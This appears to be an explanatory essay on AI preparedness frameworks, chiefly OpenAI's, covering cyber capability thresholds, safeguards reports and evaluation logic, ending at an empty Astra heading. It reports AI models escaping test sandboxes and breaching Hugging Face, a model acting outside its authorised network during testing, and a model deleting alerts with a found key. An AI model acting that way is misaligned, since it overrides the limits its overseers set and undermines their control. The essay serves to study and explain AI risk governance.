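# Preparedness frameworks and safeguards reports: how AI developers decide that residual risk is low enough

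## What a preparedness framework asks a developer to decide

A preparedness framework is a published set of rules in which an AI developer states which model abilities could enable severe harm, and what conditions must be met before it further trains, uses or releases a model with those abilities. The name comes from OpenAI. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is called the Frontier Safety Framework.

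A preparedness framework sets rules for a developer that has trained a model that can do something dangerous and has built imperfect safeguards around it. The developer must decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI attaches no number to "sufficiently", so people have to judge by weighing evidence about the model against evidence about its safeguards.

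OpenAI currently applies the full procedure to three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

### The basic terms, through one cyber model

On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws in software. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, all of which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet, and 588 of those vulnerabilities were new. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into a system, and a zero-day is a flaw unknown to the people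 who could fix it. A list of such flaws would help the maintainers of Firefox and Linux repair their software, but it would also help criminals attack it.

A *threat model* describes who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what the AI model would add. For a model of this kind, the threat might be a criminal group with money but no first-rate hackers. The group gets access to the model, uses it to search the software that hospitals or power companies depend on, collects a stock of zero-days and exploits for them, and attacks hundreds of targets before anyone can issue a fix. The model adds scarce hacking skill to a group that already had the motive and the targets.

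A *capability threshold* is a described level of ability at which the framework requires safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at Critical poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards during its development as well, whether or not it plans a release. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at the Critical threshold for cyber, given the right tools and access, can discover unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing each step. GPT-6 Cyber is also rated Critical; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

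A threshold describes what a model can do, but the likelihood of harm also depends on factors such as who can use the model and what makes misuse harder. *Safeguards* are measures that make harm less likely, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (separate models that flag or block harmful requests and answers), checking who holds an account, monitoring use, and isolating the model from the internet. The most visible safeguard for GPT-6 Cyber is trusted access, which means giving the riskier capability only to vetted users. OpenAI offered the model to a small group of customers who do authorised security work, such as attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points.

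*Residual risk* is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A thief could still take over a vetted customer's account, an employee of a legitimate security firm could turn to crime, or the vetting could miss a front company. Each may be improbable, but the developer still has to decide whether their combined probability is low enough given the size of the possible harm.

All of these are cases of *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause harm. The other main source of harm is *misalignment*, in which a model acts against the intentions of its developer or user without any attacker asking it to. OpenAI considers safeguards for the two separately because vetting customers does nothing to stop a model from breaking out of its test environment. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and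 data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes that breach as one of several in which models from leading developers escaped their sandboxes (sealed computing environments) during testing.

### From threat model to decision

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes a threat model for each tracked area well before any particular release and derives the thresholds from it. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a body of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat model.

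When a new model is a candidate for release, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, using the best software tools available, to learn how much help a determined attacker could get from it. Each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results in a *capabilities report*. The SAG reads it and concludes that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper study, for instance by outside experts. The scores alone don't decide this finding, because the SAG also considers how sound the tests were.

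If the model has crossed a threshold, staff identify the plausible ways the harm could occur in the planned release. For each of these, they name the safeguards that would address it, and for each safeguard they choose a way to measure how well it works and a level it must reach. The *safeguards report* lists the routes to harm with their matching safeguards, the evidence on how effective those safeguards are, an assessment of the residual risk, and any notable limitations of the information. OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next, so most reports should need little new testing.

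The SAG then weighs this report together with the capabilities report, the threat model, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a narrower release. Its recommendation goes to OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

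A developer thus assesses a model's capabilities and its safeguards separately, and a finding that the model is dangerous starts the safeguards assessment. This is how OpenAI could rate GPT-6 Cyber Critical and release it on the same day.

### How the frameworks came about

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of a preparedness framework in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed on 18 December with a trial version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). In May 2024, at a summit of governments and companies in Seoul, sixteen developers promised to publish policies of this kind, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

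METR found some form of safeguard for released models in all twelve documents, but capability thresholds in only nine and conditions for halting development in eight. The companies also borrow from one another. OpenAI notes that it pairs a capabilities report with a safeguards report, much as Anthropic's revised policy does, and that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

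OpenAI replaced the beta with version 2 on 15 April 2025. The company wrote that it had until then been confident its models were safe to release in the tracked areas because, even without safeguards, they were not capable enough to pose severe risks. It gave as its reason for the update that it expected this argument to stop holding soon, which explains much of the new text. A developer that can no longer argue that its model is incapable of severe harm has to argue that people will not manage to use it for such harm, and that claim needs different evidence.

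### From a second score to a case for each safeguard

The beta had rested on scores. OpenAI (2023) graded models from low through medium and high to critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and the ability to act autonomously. It planned to run the same evaluations twice. The first run, on versions without protections, including versions trained specially for the misuse in question, would give a "pre-mitigation" level. The second, on the model with its protections in place, would give a "post-mitigation" level. Two rules followed:

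- OpenAI could release only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below.
- It could develop further only models with a post-mitigation score of high or below.

A model that writes working exploits against well-defended targets in testing would score high. Under the beta framework, OpenAI would train it to refuse such requests and repeat the test. If the model then refused, its score would fall to medium, and OpenAI could release it. This method is appealing because it measures the danger on the same scale before and after the training.

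In version 2, OpenAI abandoned the practice of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model, calling it "flawed". OpenAI does not explain the objection in the change log, but it is probably that a low score on the second run is ambiguous. The score may mean that attackers cannot get the help they want, or only that nobody phrased the test questions the way an attacker would. People regularly find jailbreaks, inputs that make a model give help it was trained to refuse, and a model can refuse every question on a test and still be vulnerable to one. The beta partly addressed this, because OpenAI intended to test the safeguarded model under the "worst known case", but that leaves out attacks the developer has not thought of.

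The other, more fundamental difficulty is that many protections are not part of the model. The beta itself suggested that restricting a release to trusted parties could be an effective mitigation, but vetting customers does not change the model's answers, so its score would still be high if the test were run again. The same is true of banning abusive accounts or having staff investigate suspicious use. Under a strict reading, the beta's method would have given these measures no credit, and GPT-6 Cyber, which customers want because it writes exploits, could hardly have passed. Version 2's change log states the underlying principle that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability.

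OpenAI now measures capability with refusals turned off and tests each safeguard with a method suited to it. For refusals, testers can count how often skilled attackers succeed with a given amount of time and money. For monitoring, OpenAI can measure what share of harmful use the monitors catch and how fast staff respond. For account checks, testers can try to open new accounts without being detected. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the resulting reports. Capabilities reports replaced the beta's "Scorecard", and safeguards reports contain the rest of the argument that residual risk is low enough.

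Under the beta, a post-mitigation score of high meant a model could not be released. Version 2 has no such overall threshold. OpenAI sets the required level for each safeguard case by case, then judges whether the safeguards together are sufficient. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review by a newsletter that follows AI companies' safety practices, credits version 2 with clearer thinking about how evaluations and protections fit together. It also objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the passages on safeguards generally don't state the level of assurance required.

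The objection is right about the text of Version 2. OpenAI could claim that either a strong safeguards report or a thin one showed it had sufficiently minimized a risk, and the wording gives no way to tell them apart. But the beta's threshold was less strict than it looked, because a model could get under it by learning to refuse the test questions. Whether a risk has been sufficiently minimized is a better question, though Version 2 lets the people answering it decide what counts as sufficient.

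### The legal counterpart and the unfinished rewrite

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one. The European Union's code of practice under its AI Act sets similar requirements for the companies that sign it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both. It covers harms starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

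When OpenAI wrote version 2 of its framework, it had no model at Critical, and it expected to update the framework before it had one. In the meantime, version 2 requires the company to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified safeguards and security standards fit for that level. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cites the Hugging Face breach and preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. Two weeks later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical.

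Several parts of a new approach have appeared since. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and said that the company was working on a framework to codify such practices. Its ideal is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it is released to outside customers. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that, around the start of December, chief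 executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry, with developers showing adequate safeguards before they pass each one.

None of these is the rewritten framework, and no new version had appeared by 4 December 2026. Version 2 therefore still applies, and OpenAI used its levels to rate GPT-6 Cyber in November. OpenAI has written about safeguards for a Critical model in blog posts, but the framework itself still contains the stopgap from April 2025.

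## Setting the threshold for dangerous cyber capability

The cyber thresholds that OpenAI applied to Astra and GPT-6 Cyber date from April 2025, and each fills only a few lines of a table. Their wording matters a great deal because a model just short of the High threshold needs no safeguards under the Preparedness Framework. Before writing either threshold, OpenAI had to decide that cyberattacks belonged in the framework.

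### Why OpenAI tracks cyber capability

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

A risk is plausible if someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm. For cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to write out such paths in detail, including the flaws and techniques used at each stage and the resulting damage. Companies should then look for bottlenecks, the stages where an attacker would need AI help or gain a lot from it. For a criminal group with money but no first-rate hackers, the bottleneck is finding and exploiting flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

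A risk is measurable if tests can closely track the potential for the harm. Cyber risk fits this definition well because a computer can check whether an exploit gives the attacker control of the target machine. Nuclear risk fits it poorly. Partly because nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside classified settings, OpenAI moved them to its "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Cyber tests still measure something several steps short of the harm, such as whether a browser exploit works rather than whether an attacker could cut off a hospital's power.

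Cyberattacks meet the severity criterion less clearly than the others. NotPetya, one of the most destructive cyberattacks on record, spread from Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate. To cause what OpenAI defines as severe harm, an attacker would have to repeat NotPetya many times, or disable something like a power grid for long enough that thousands of people died. The case for tracking cyber therefore depends on AI making attacks much larger or much more frequent than they have been.

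"Net new" means that an outcome was out of reach without frontier AI, using the tools of, for example, 2021. OpenAI counts an outcome as new if the scale, the attacker or the cost is new. This matters for cyber because intelligence agencies with large specialist teams could already break into well-defended systems in 2021. AI might let a small gang do the same thing cheaply. The fixed date also stops the baseline from rising with each new model, since a model isn't harmless just because last year's was nearly as good.

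The last criterion is that people feel the harm immediately, or that no feasible measure can prevent it once the outcome has occurred. A power cut easily meets this criterion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, nevertheless considers cyber misuse relatively low-stakes when customers can reach a model only through the developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw the model and he expects people to notice small-scale misuse before anyone attempts it on a large scale. This is a good argument about criminals who attack as soon as they can, but it is weaker for a group that quietly collects exploits for months and uses them all in one week, because the group would still have the exploits after the developer withdrew the model.

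OpenAI used the same criteria to drop persuasion from the framework, arguing that its risks don't fit the definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, finds this argument "entirely unpersuasive". He points to the beta's Critical level for persuasion, which described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief they would normally resist. He grants that society has to provide much of the answer to persuasive AI, but he doesn't think this excuses OpenAI. He objects to how high OpenAI set the threshold for severe harm, which cyberattacks would meet only if they went far beyond past ones.

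### The wording of High and Critical

OpenAI rates a model High in cyber if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and it names two ways a model could do this. A model reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions.

| Level | What the model does | Against what | What a human contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Automates a cyber operation from start to finish | "Reasonably hardened targets" | Not specified |
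| High | Automates finding and exploiting flaws | "Operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | Not specified |
| Critical | With tools, finds zero-days of all severity levels and builds working exploits for them | Many hardened, real-world critical systems | Nothing |
| Critical | Devises and carries out a new attack strategy from start to finish | Hardened targets | Only a high-level goal |

At the High level, OpenAI expects existing kinds of attacks to increase so much that they might upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. A High model that can also act alone for long periods might get around the sandboxes and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all other risks. The High level therefore calls for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company, and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical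 level, OpenAI's concern is that one person or group could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure, with methods that defenders have never seen.

OpenAI's framework doesn't define the key phrases in these thresholds, but their ordinary meaning in computer security gives a fair idea of what each threshold requires.

Hardening a system means reducing the ways into it, for instance by installing updates promptly, switching off unneeded services, limiting what each account may do and watching for intruders. A *reasonably hardened target* is presumably an organisation that has taken these standard steps without reaching the level of a military network. Good evidence that a model can breach such a target would come from a realistic test network with current updates and active monitoring, in which the model starts outside and reaches a stated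 objective, such as copying a protected database, in a fair share of repeated attempts. Success on a network with deliberately planted flaws and no monitoring would be much weaker evidence. Even with a realistic test, the term remains imprecise, because a regional bank and a secondary school could both claim to be reasonably hardened, and a model might breach the school on every attempt but never breach the bank.

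*Operationally relevant vulnerabilities.* An operationally relevant flaw is one that an attacker would want to use in a real operation, because the software is common, the flaw is reachable and the exploit works reliably. Many flaws are useless to an attacker because they crash a program without giving control of it, or exist only in a configuration that nobody uses. A model would satisfy this wording if it found operationally relevant flaws in current versions of widely used software and wrote exploits that experts could reproduce. The flaws need not be zero-days. A model that turned each newly announced flaw into a reliable exploit within minutes, before most users had installed the fix, would arguably also remove a bottleneck, although OpenAI's reference to discovery suggests that it means more than this.

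Read strictly, "without human intervention" means that nobody helps the model between the first instruction and the finished exploit. Evaluators could show this with complete logs of each run, including every human message. The framework allows the model to use tools, so a person may build the software around it in advance. When OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold, it paraphrased the condition as "without a person guiding each step", which is a looser test. If someone stepped in twice during a three-day run to get the model out of a dead end, the run would fail the strict test but could pass the looser one.

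The definition of Critical contains other terms that are open to interpretation. "Many" systems could be five or fifty. "All severity levels" presumably requires exploits for the most serious flaws as well as minor ones, though OpenAI doesn't say in what proportion. The condition about new attack strategies requires someone to judge what counts as new, and most attacks combine familiar techniques in a new order. A panel of experienced attackers could make that judgement, but two panels might disagree.

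Stein-Perlman complains that the High threshold "sounds pretty vague" and depends on automation. He notes that AI could massively boost human hackers well before it replaced them, which he would also find frightening. OpenAI's definition might cover that case. A model reaches High by removing bottlenecks, "including" by the two kinds of automation, so a model that made a mediocre hacker ten times as productive might qualify without automating anything from start to finish. However, OpenAI is not obliged to read the definition that way.

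He also thought in 2025 that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI classified a model as Critical less than seventeen months after publishing the threshold, so the level was at least within reach. A related concern remains, because the framework requires only the High safeguards for any model between High and Critical, even though such a model can be far more dangerous than one that has just reached High.

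### The same words under a lower harm limit

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, has three cyber tiers. At Tier 1, a model offers help equivalent to public resources, or gives material technical assistance to operations that use known methods of attack. Tier 2 uses almost the same wording as High, but adds that small organisations gain substantial ability from the model. Tier 3 repeats the two conditions for Critical nearly word for word.

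OpenAI gives examples for each tier, which make the thresholds somewhat easier to apply. A Tier 2 model shows some technical novelty in finding and exploiting flaws. It can run either long, stealthy campaigns or short, aggressive ones, and is consistent enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. A Tier 3 model directs its own campaign and adapts when defences stop it.

The definition of harm, however, is very different. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is at least a hundred times higher than the governance framework's $1 billion, and dozens of times higher than its 50 deaths. OpenAI designed the governance framework to meet legal requirements. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size.

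The two documents can reasonably define harm differently, but it is harder to see why their capability thresholds should be nearly identical. If OpenAI had worked back from the harm to the ability needed to cause it, a harm limit a hundred times lower should have produced a lower capability threshold. NotPetya did about ten times the minimum damage the governance framework covers, and its makers spread it largely with techniques that were already public. A model that materially helped with such an attack could be classed as Tier 1.

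OpenAI partly addresses this by using the tiers as one input. The governance framework also requires it to weigh the scale and probability of harm before accepting a risk, so a Tier 1 model could in principle still call for stronger measures. The document describes the cyber tiers as a system that "seeks to quantify model capabilities" and incorporates risk estimates, but the published descriptions contain no numbers, so a reader can't tell how a risk estimate would move a model from one tier to the next.

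### Anthropic has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out four thresholds, but none specifies how good at hacking a model must be before Anthropic has to respond. The thresholds concern help with producing known chemical or biological weapons, help with developing new ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. A model with strong hacking skills could make several of these dangers worse, for example by sabotaging the company that runs it.

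Anthropic may have made this omission because its policy is about catastrophic harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and most imaginable cyberattacks would be less severe. The company covers legal definitions, including California's, in separate compliance documents.

Anthropic has also moved away from thresholds that trigger fixed measures. Its earlier policies defined capability levels and the protections each one required, called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Since version 3.0, in February 2026, the policy has instead recommended that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Anthropic says AI is developing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will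 show that a model has passed a threshold, or which measures will then be enough. It admits that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

Some of Anthropic's remaining thresholds are more exact than OpenAI's cyber ones. The threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is that a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, the specialists might number in the hundreds, and "otherwise" means a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For automated AI research, one test is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

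A cyber threshold in the same style might describe a team with a stated budget and no specialist in exploits. A model would cross the threshold if it let that team do what only a few hundred people in the world can do now. Evaluators would still have to use judgement, but they would be judging the same attackers against the same baseline.

### Google DeepMind's cyber level

Google DeepMind has a formal cyber level. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, lists cyber under misuse, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind bases the framework on "critical capability levels", its thresholds for identifying the gravest threats. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the cyber level when it gave attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe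 scale.

Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a statement about risk than OpenAI's, because expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. OpenAI describes things a model can do and leaves the link to severe harm implicit, while Google DeepMind states the link but doesn't specify which abilities would establish it. An evaluator could apply OpenAI's definition more directly to test results. Applying Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how many attackers would use the model and how successful they would be.

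In the same revision of September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. It applies some protections before a model reaches those levels. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, one of which covers a model's stealth and situational awareness. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited external accountability. This reliance matters more when a threshold rests on an estimate of expected harm, because outsiders can't reproduce the estimate from the published wording.

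### Deriving a threshold from a risk limit

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both express their cyber thresholds in words, but some researchers would start from a number. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung describe this approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk, such as a rule that an AI system must not raise the probability of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer then works out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit and sets its capability thresholds accordingly.

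A simple version of the calculation looks like this:

added risk per year ≈ attack attempts per year × increase in each attempt's chance of success × chance that a success causes the harm

Suppose a developer will accept at most one additional chance in 1,000 per year of a cyberattack that costs more than $100 billion. Suppose also that attackers with access to the model make 100 serious attempts a year, and that 1 in 100 successful attacks grows to that size. The model may then raise each attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The developer would look for the level of skill at which a model starts to give more help than that, and put the threshold there. (All of these figures are invented for illustration.)

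This calculation gives the developer a reason for its threshold. If a legislator lowers the harm limit from hundreds of billions of dollars to $1 billion, successful attacks will reach it far more often, so the permitted increase in attackers' success falls. The developer would then have to move the threshold or explain why not. Without such a calculation, harm limits can differ greatly while the thresholds barely differ, as in OpenAI's two frameworks, which have nearly identical cyber wording.

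SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built cyber risk models of this type. They break an attack into steps and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the resulting damage. Human experts and language models simulating experts estimate these factors from an AI model's scores on hacking benchmarks, and repeated random sampling combines the estimates into a range for the overall risk. In principle, a developer could work backwards from its risk limit to the corresponding benchmark score.

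The usual reply is that the inputs are too uncertain to support a threshold, and the invented example shows how serious this problem is. If only 1 successful attack in 1,000 grows past $100 billion, the permitted increase rises from 0.1 to 1 percentage point. If attackers instead make 1,000 attempts a year, it falls to 0.01. Nobody has seen a $100 billion cyberattack, so either figure could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten, and together these errors give a hundredfold range for the permitted increase. A threshold at one end of that range might allow a model that a threshold at the other end would forbid. Inferring real attacks from benchmark scores adds more uncertainty, and a model that gets full marks on a benchmark may be more capable than the benchmark can measure.

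Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung largely accept this. They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They also think regulators are ultimately better placed than companies to say how much risk society should accept.

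This compromise seems right for cyber. A company that writes "reasonably hardened targets" instead of a probability is still uncertain about the number of attackers. It has also still guessed how much harm a model with that ability would cause, but hasn't published the guess. If it published a calculation with wide ranges, critics could dispute particular figures, and the company could then set its threshold towards the cautious end. The danger is false precision, since a company that wants to release a model could pick convenient inputs and present the result as a finding. Companies could abuse verbal thresholds in the same way, though readers are less likely to mistake those for measurements.

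In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman suggest basing industry-wide capability thresholds on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", and acknowledge that interpreting any shared standard will take some judgement.

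A perplexity threshold would be precise, but it would not be a risk threshold. Perplexity tracks general ability and can't distinguish a model with strong cyber skills from an equally capable one without them. The threshold also has no stated limit on harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. Outsiders also can't verify the values OpenAI has published, which come from its internal code.

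## Judging whether a model has reached the threshold

Staff measure abilities close to those in OpenAI's cyber thresholds and infer from the results whether a model has reached a threshold. They can't test the abilities directly, because no developer would let a model attack a real power company to see whether it succeeds.

Developers begin with automated tests, which OpenAI calls *scalable evaluations* and runs on every model its framework covers. For each test, OpenAI sets a score in advance, called the *indicative threshold*. Setting it in advance makes it harder for staff to change it after seeing a result that would delay a launch. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the public document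 on tests and safeguards released with the model.

Staff also record in the capabilities report anything that should affect how the SAG reads the scores, such as a fault in a test. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the SAG may conclude that the model hasn't crossed the capability threshold and recommend no further action. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a *deep dive*, which is slower and more expensive than the automated tests. Experts might spend days attacking real software with the model, or an outside company might run its own tests. Deep dives also check the automated results, since experts may get a model to do something its scores suggested it couldn't.

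### Bringing out a model's full ability

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because refusals lower the score but would stop once an attacker found a jailbreak. It also uses the most capable settings and the best available scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run tools and work through long tasks).

Refusals can badly distort a model's score. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63.33% of the questions correctly, below the indicative threshold of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI uses this adjustment to get a cautious upper estimate when it tests a model that still refuses.

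Outside testers also remove protections. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, switched off the cyber classifiers on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI "to measure underlying capability". AISI also gave the model live internet access, as a human attacker would have. Conditions like these reveal the most about a model's ability, but they also make the test more dangerous to run. During AISI's runs, Sol took two actions outside the simulated network it was authorised to attack.

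Even thorough testing shows only what a model did under one set of conditions, so OpenAI treats each result as a lower bound on ability. Small choices by the tester can change the result. When Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.3-Codex, the model sometimes asked for hints or gave up, against its instructions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Irregular then restarted the model and made it continue. A tester who stopped the first time the model gave up could have recorded a lower score. Attackers may also have better scaffolds in six months than testers have now.

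### What a pass or a failure proves

Because every result is only a lower bound on what a model can do, the SAG relies on tests much easier than the threshold to conclude that a model lacks an ability. A model that can carry out a whole attack on a defended company network should have little trouble with a small, undefended practice network. If a model fails on the practice network after testers have made a serious effort to help it succeed, it very probably can't attack the defended one either. The SAG learns much less from a pass, because many models that can handle the practice network would fail against a real one.

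Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose the SAG starts with a 20% belief that a model has reached High. A model at High would pass the easy test 98% of the time, and a model below High would pass it half the time. Then:

chance of High after a failure = (0.20 × 0.02) ÷ (0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 1%

chance of High after a pass = (0.20 × 0.98) ÷ (0.20 × 0.98 + 0.80 × 0.50) ≈ 33%

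If the model fails the test, it is almost certainly below High. A pass leaves a one-in-three chance that it has reached High, which is too large to ignore.

A model's failure on the test is less reassuring if elicitation, the effort to bring out its full ability, was poor. If testers use a poor scaffold, so that a model at High would pass only 70% of the time, a model that fails has a 13% chance of being at High instead of 1%.

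OpenAI calls the passing scores on its easier cyber tests "canary thresholds", and describes passing all of them as "necessary but not sufficient" for High. A model that passes may therefore not be High, but OpenAI has treated such models as if they were. If the model is in fact harmless, this means refusing some legitimate requests and asking some honest customers for identification. The opposite mistake would be much more serious, because OpenAI would release a High model without the safeguards that the framework requires.

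This makes "cannot rule out" the working threshold, which is lower than the written one. OpenAI writes in the framework that it wants evaluations with high recall (they catch nearly every model that has crossed the written threshold) and high precision (they raise few false alarms). Easy tests give high recall but lower precision.

### GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model treated as High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid detection. It used one automated test for each skill.

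| Test | Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag, professional level | Finding and exploiting flaws | About the same as its predecessor | About the same as its successor | Planning and running a whole campaign |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 90% | 87% | Anything other than web applications |
| Cyber Range | End-to-end operations | 80% | 53% | Active defences and the clutter of a real network |

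In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break a prepared system to recover hidden text. CVE-Bench uses real flaws in web applications, and OpenAI gave the model neither the source code nor a description of the flaws. Cyber Range is a set of emulated networks in which the model must plan an attack and link several break-ins to reach a goal.

OpenAI ran each of the 15 Cyber Range scenarios 16 times and counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 scenarios, or 80%, but its success rate across all attempts could be lower. Counting one success in 16 is reasonable for a threshold about ability, since an attacker can often try again. But if the target had active monitoring, the 15 failures might well have exposed the attacker.

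One of the three failed scenarios required the model to avoid setting off too many alerts. On early runs it set them off, then found a key that someone had left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. OpenAI described this shortcut as realistic but unintended and removed it, after which the model no longer succeeded. OpenAI's rule of counting only the fixed version may understate the model's ability, because a real attacker would use a carelessly stored key.

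Results from Irregular, an outside evaluator, were weaker. GPT-5.3-Codex had average success rates of 86% on simulated network attacks, 72% on finding and exploiting flaws, and 53% on evading defences. The older GPT-5.2 Thinking had scored 100%, 80% and 53% on the same challenges, although with different software around it. Irregular also tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios with realistic constraints, and the model didn't solve any of them.

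OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High capability in cybersecurity. But the model had passed all three canary thresholds, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* had described GPT-5.2-Codex as very capable in cybersecurity but below High. Given Irregular's results, GPT-5.3-Codex may well have been below High too. Treating it as High was still a reasonable precaution, because OpenAI no longer had a test that the model failed clearly enough to rule out High.

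### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

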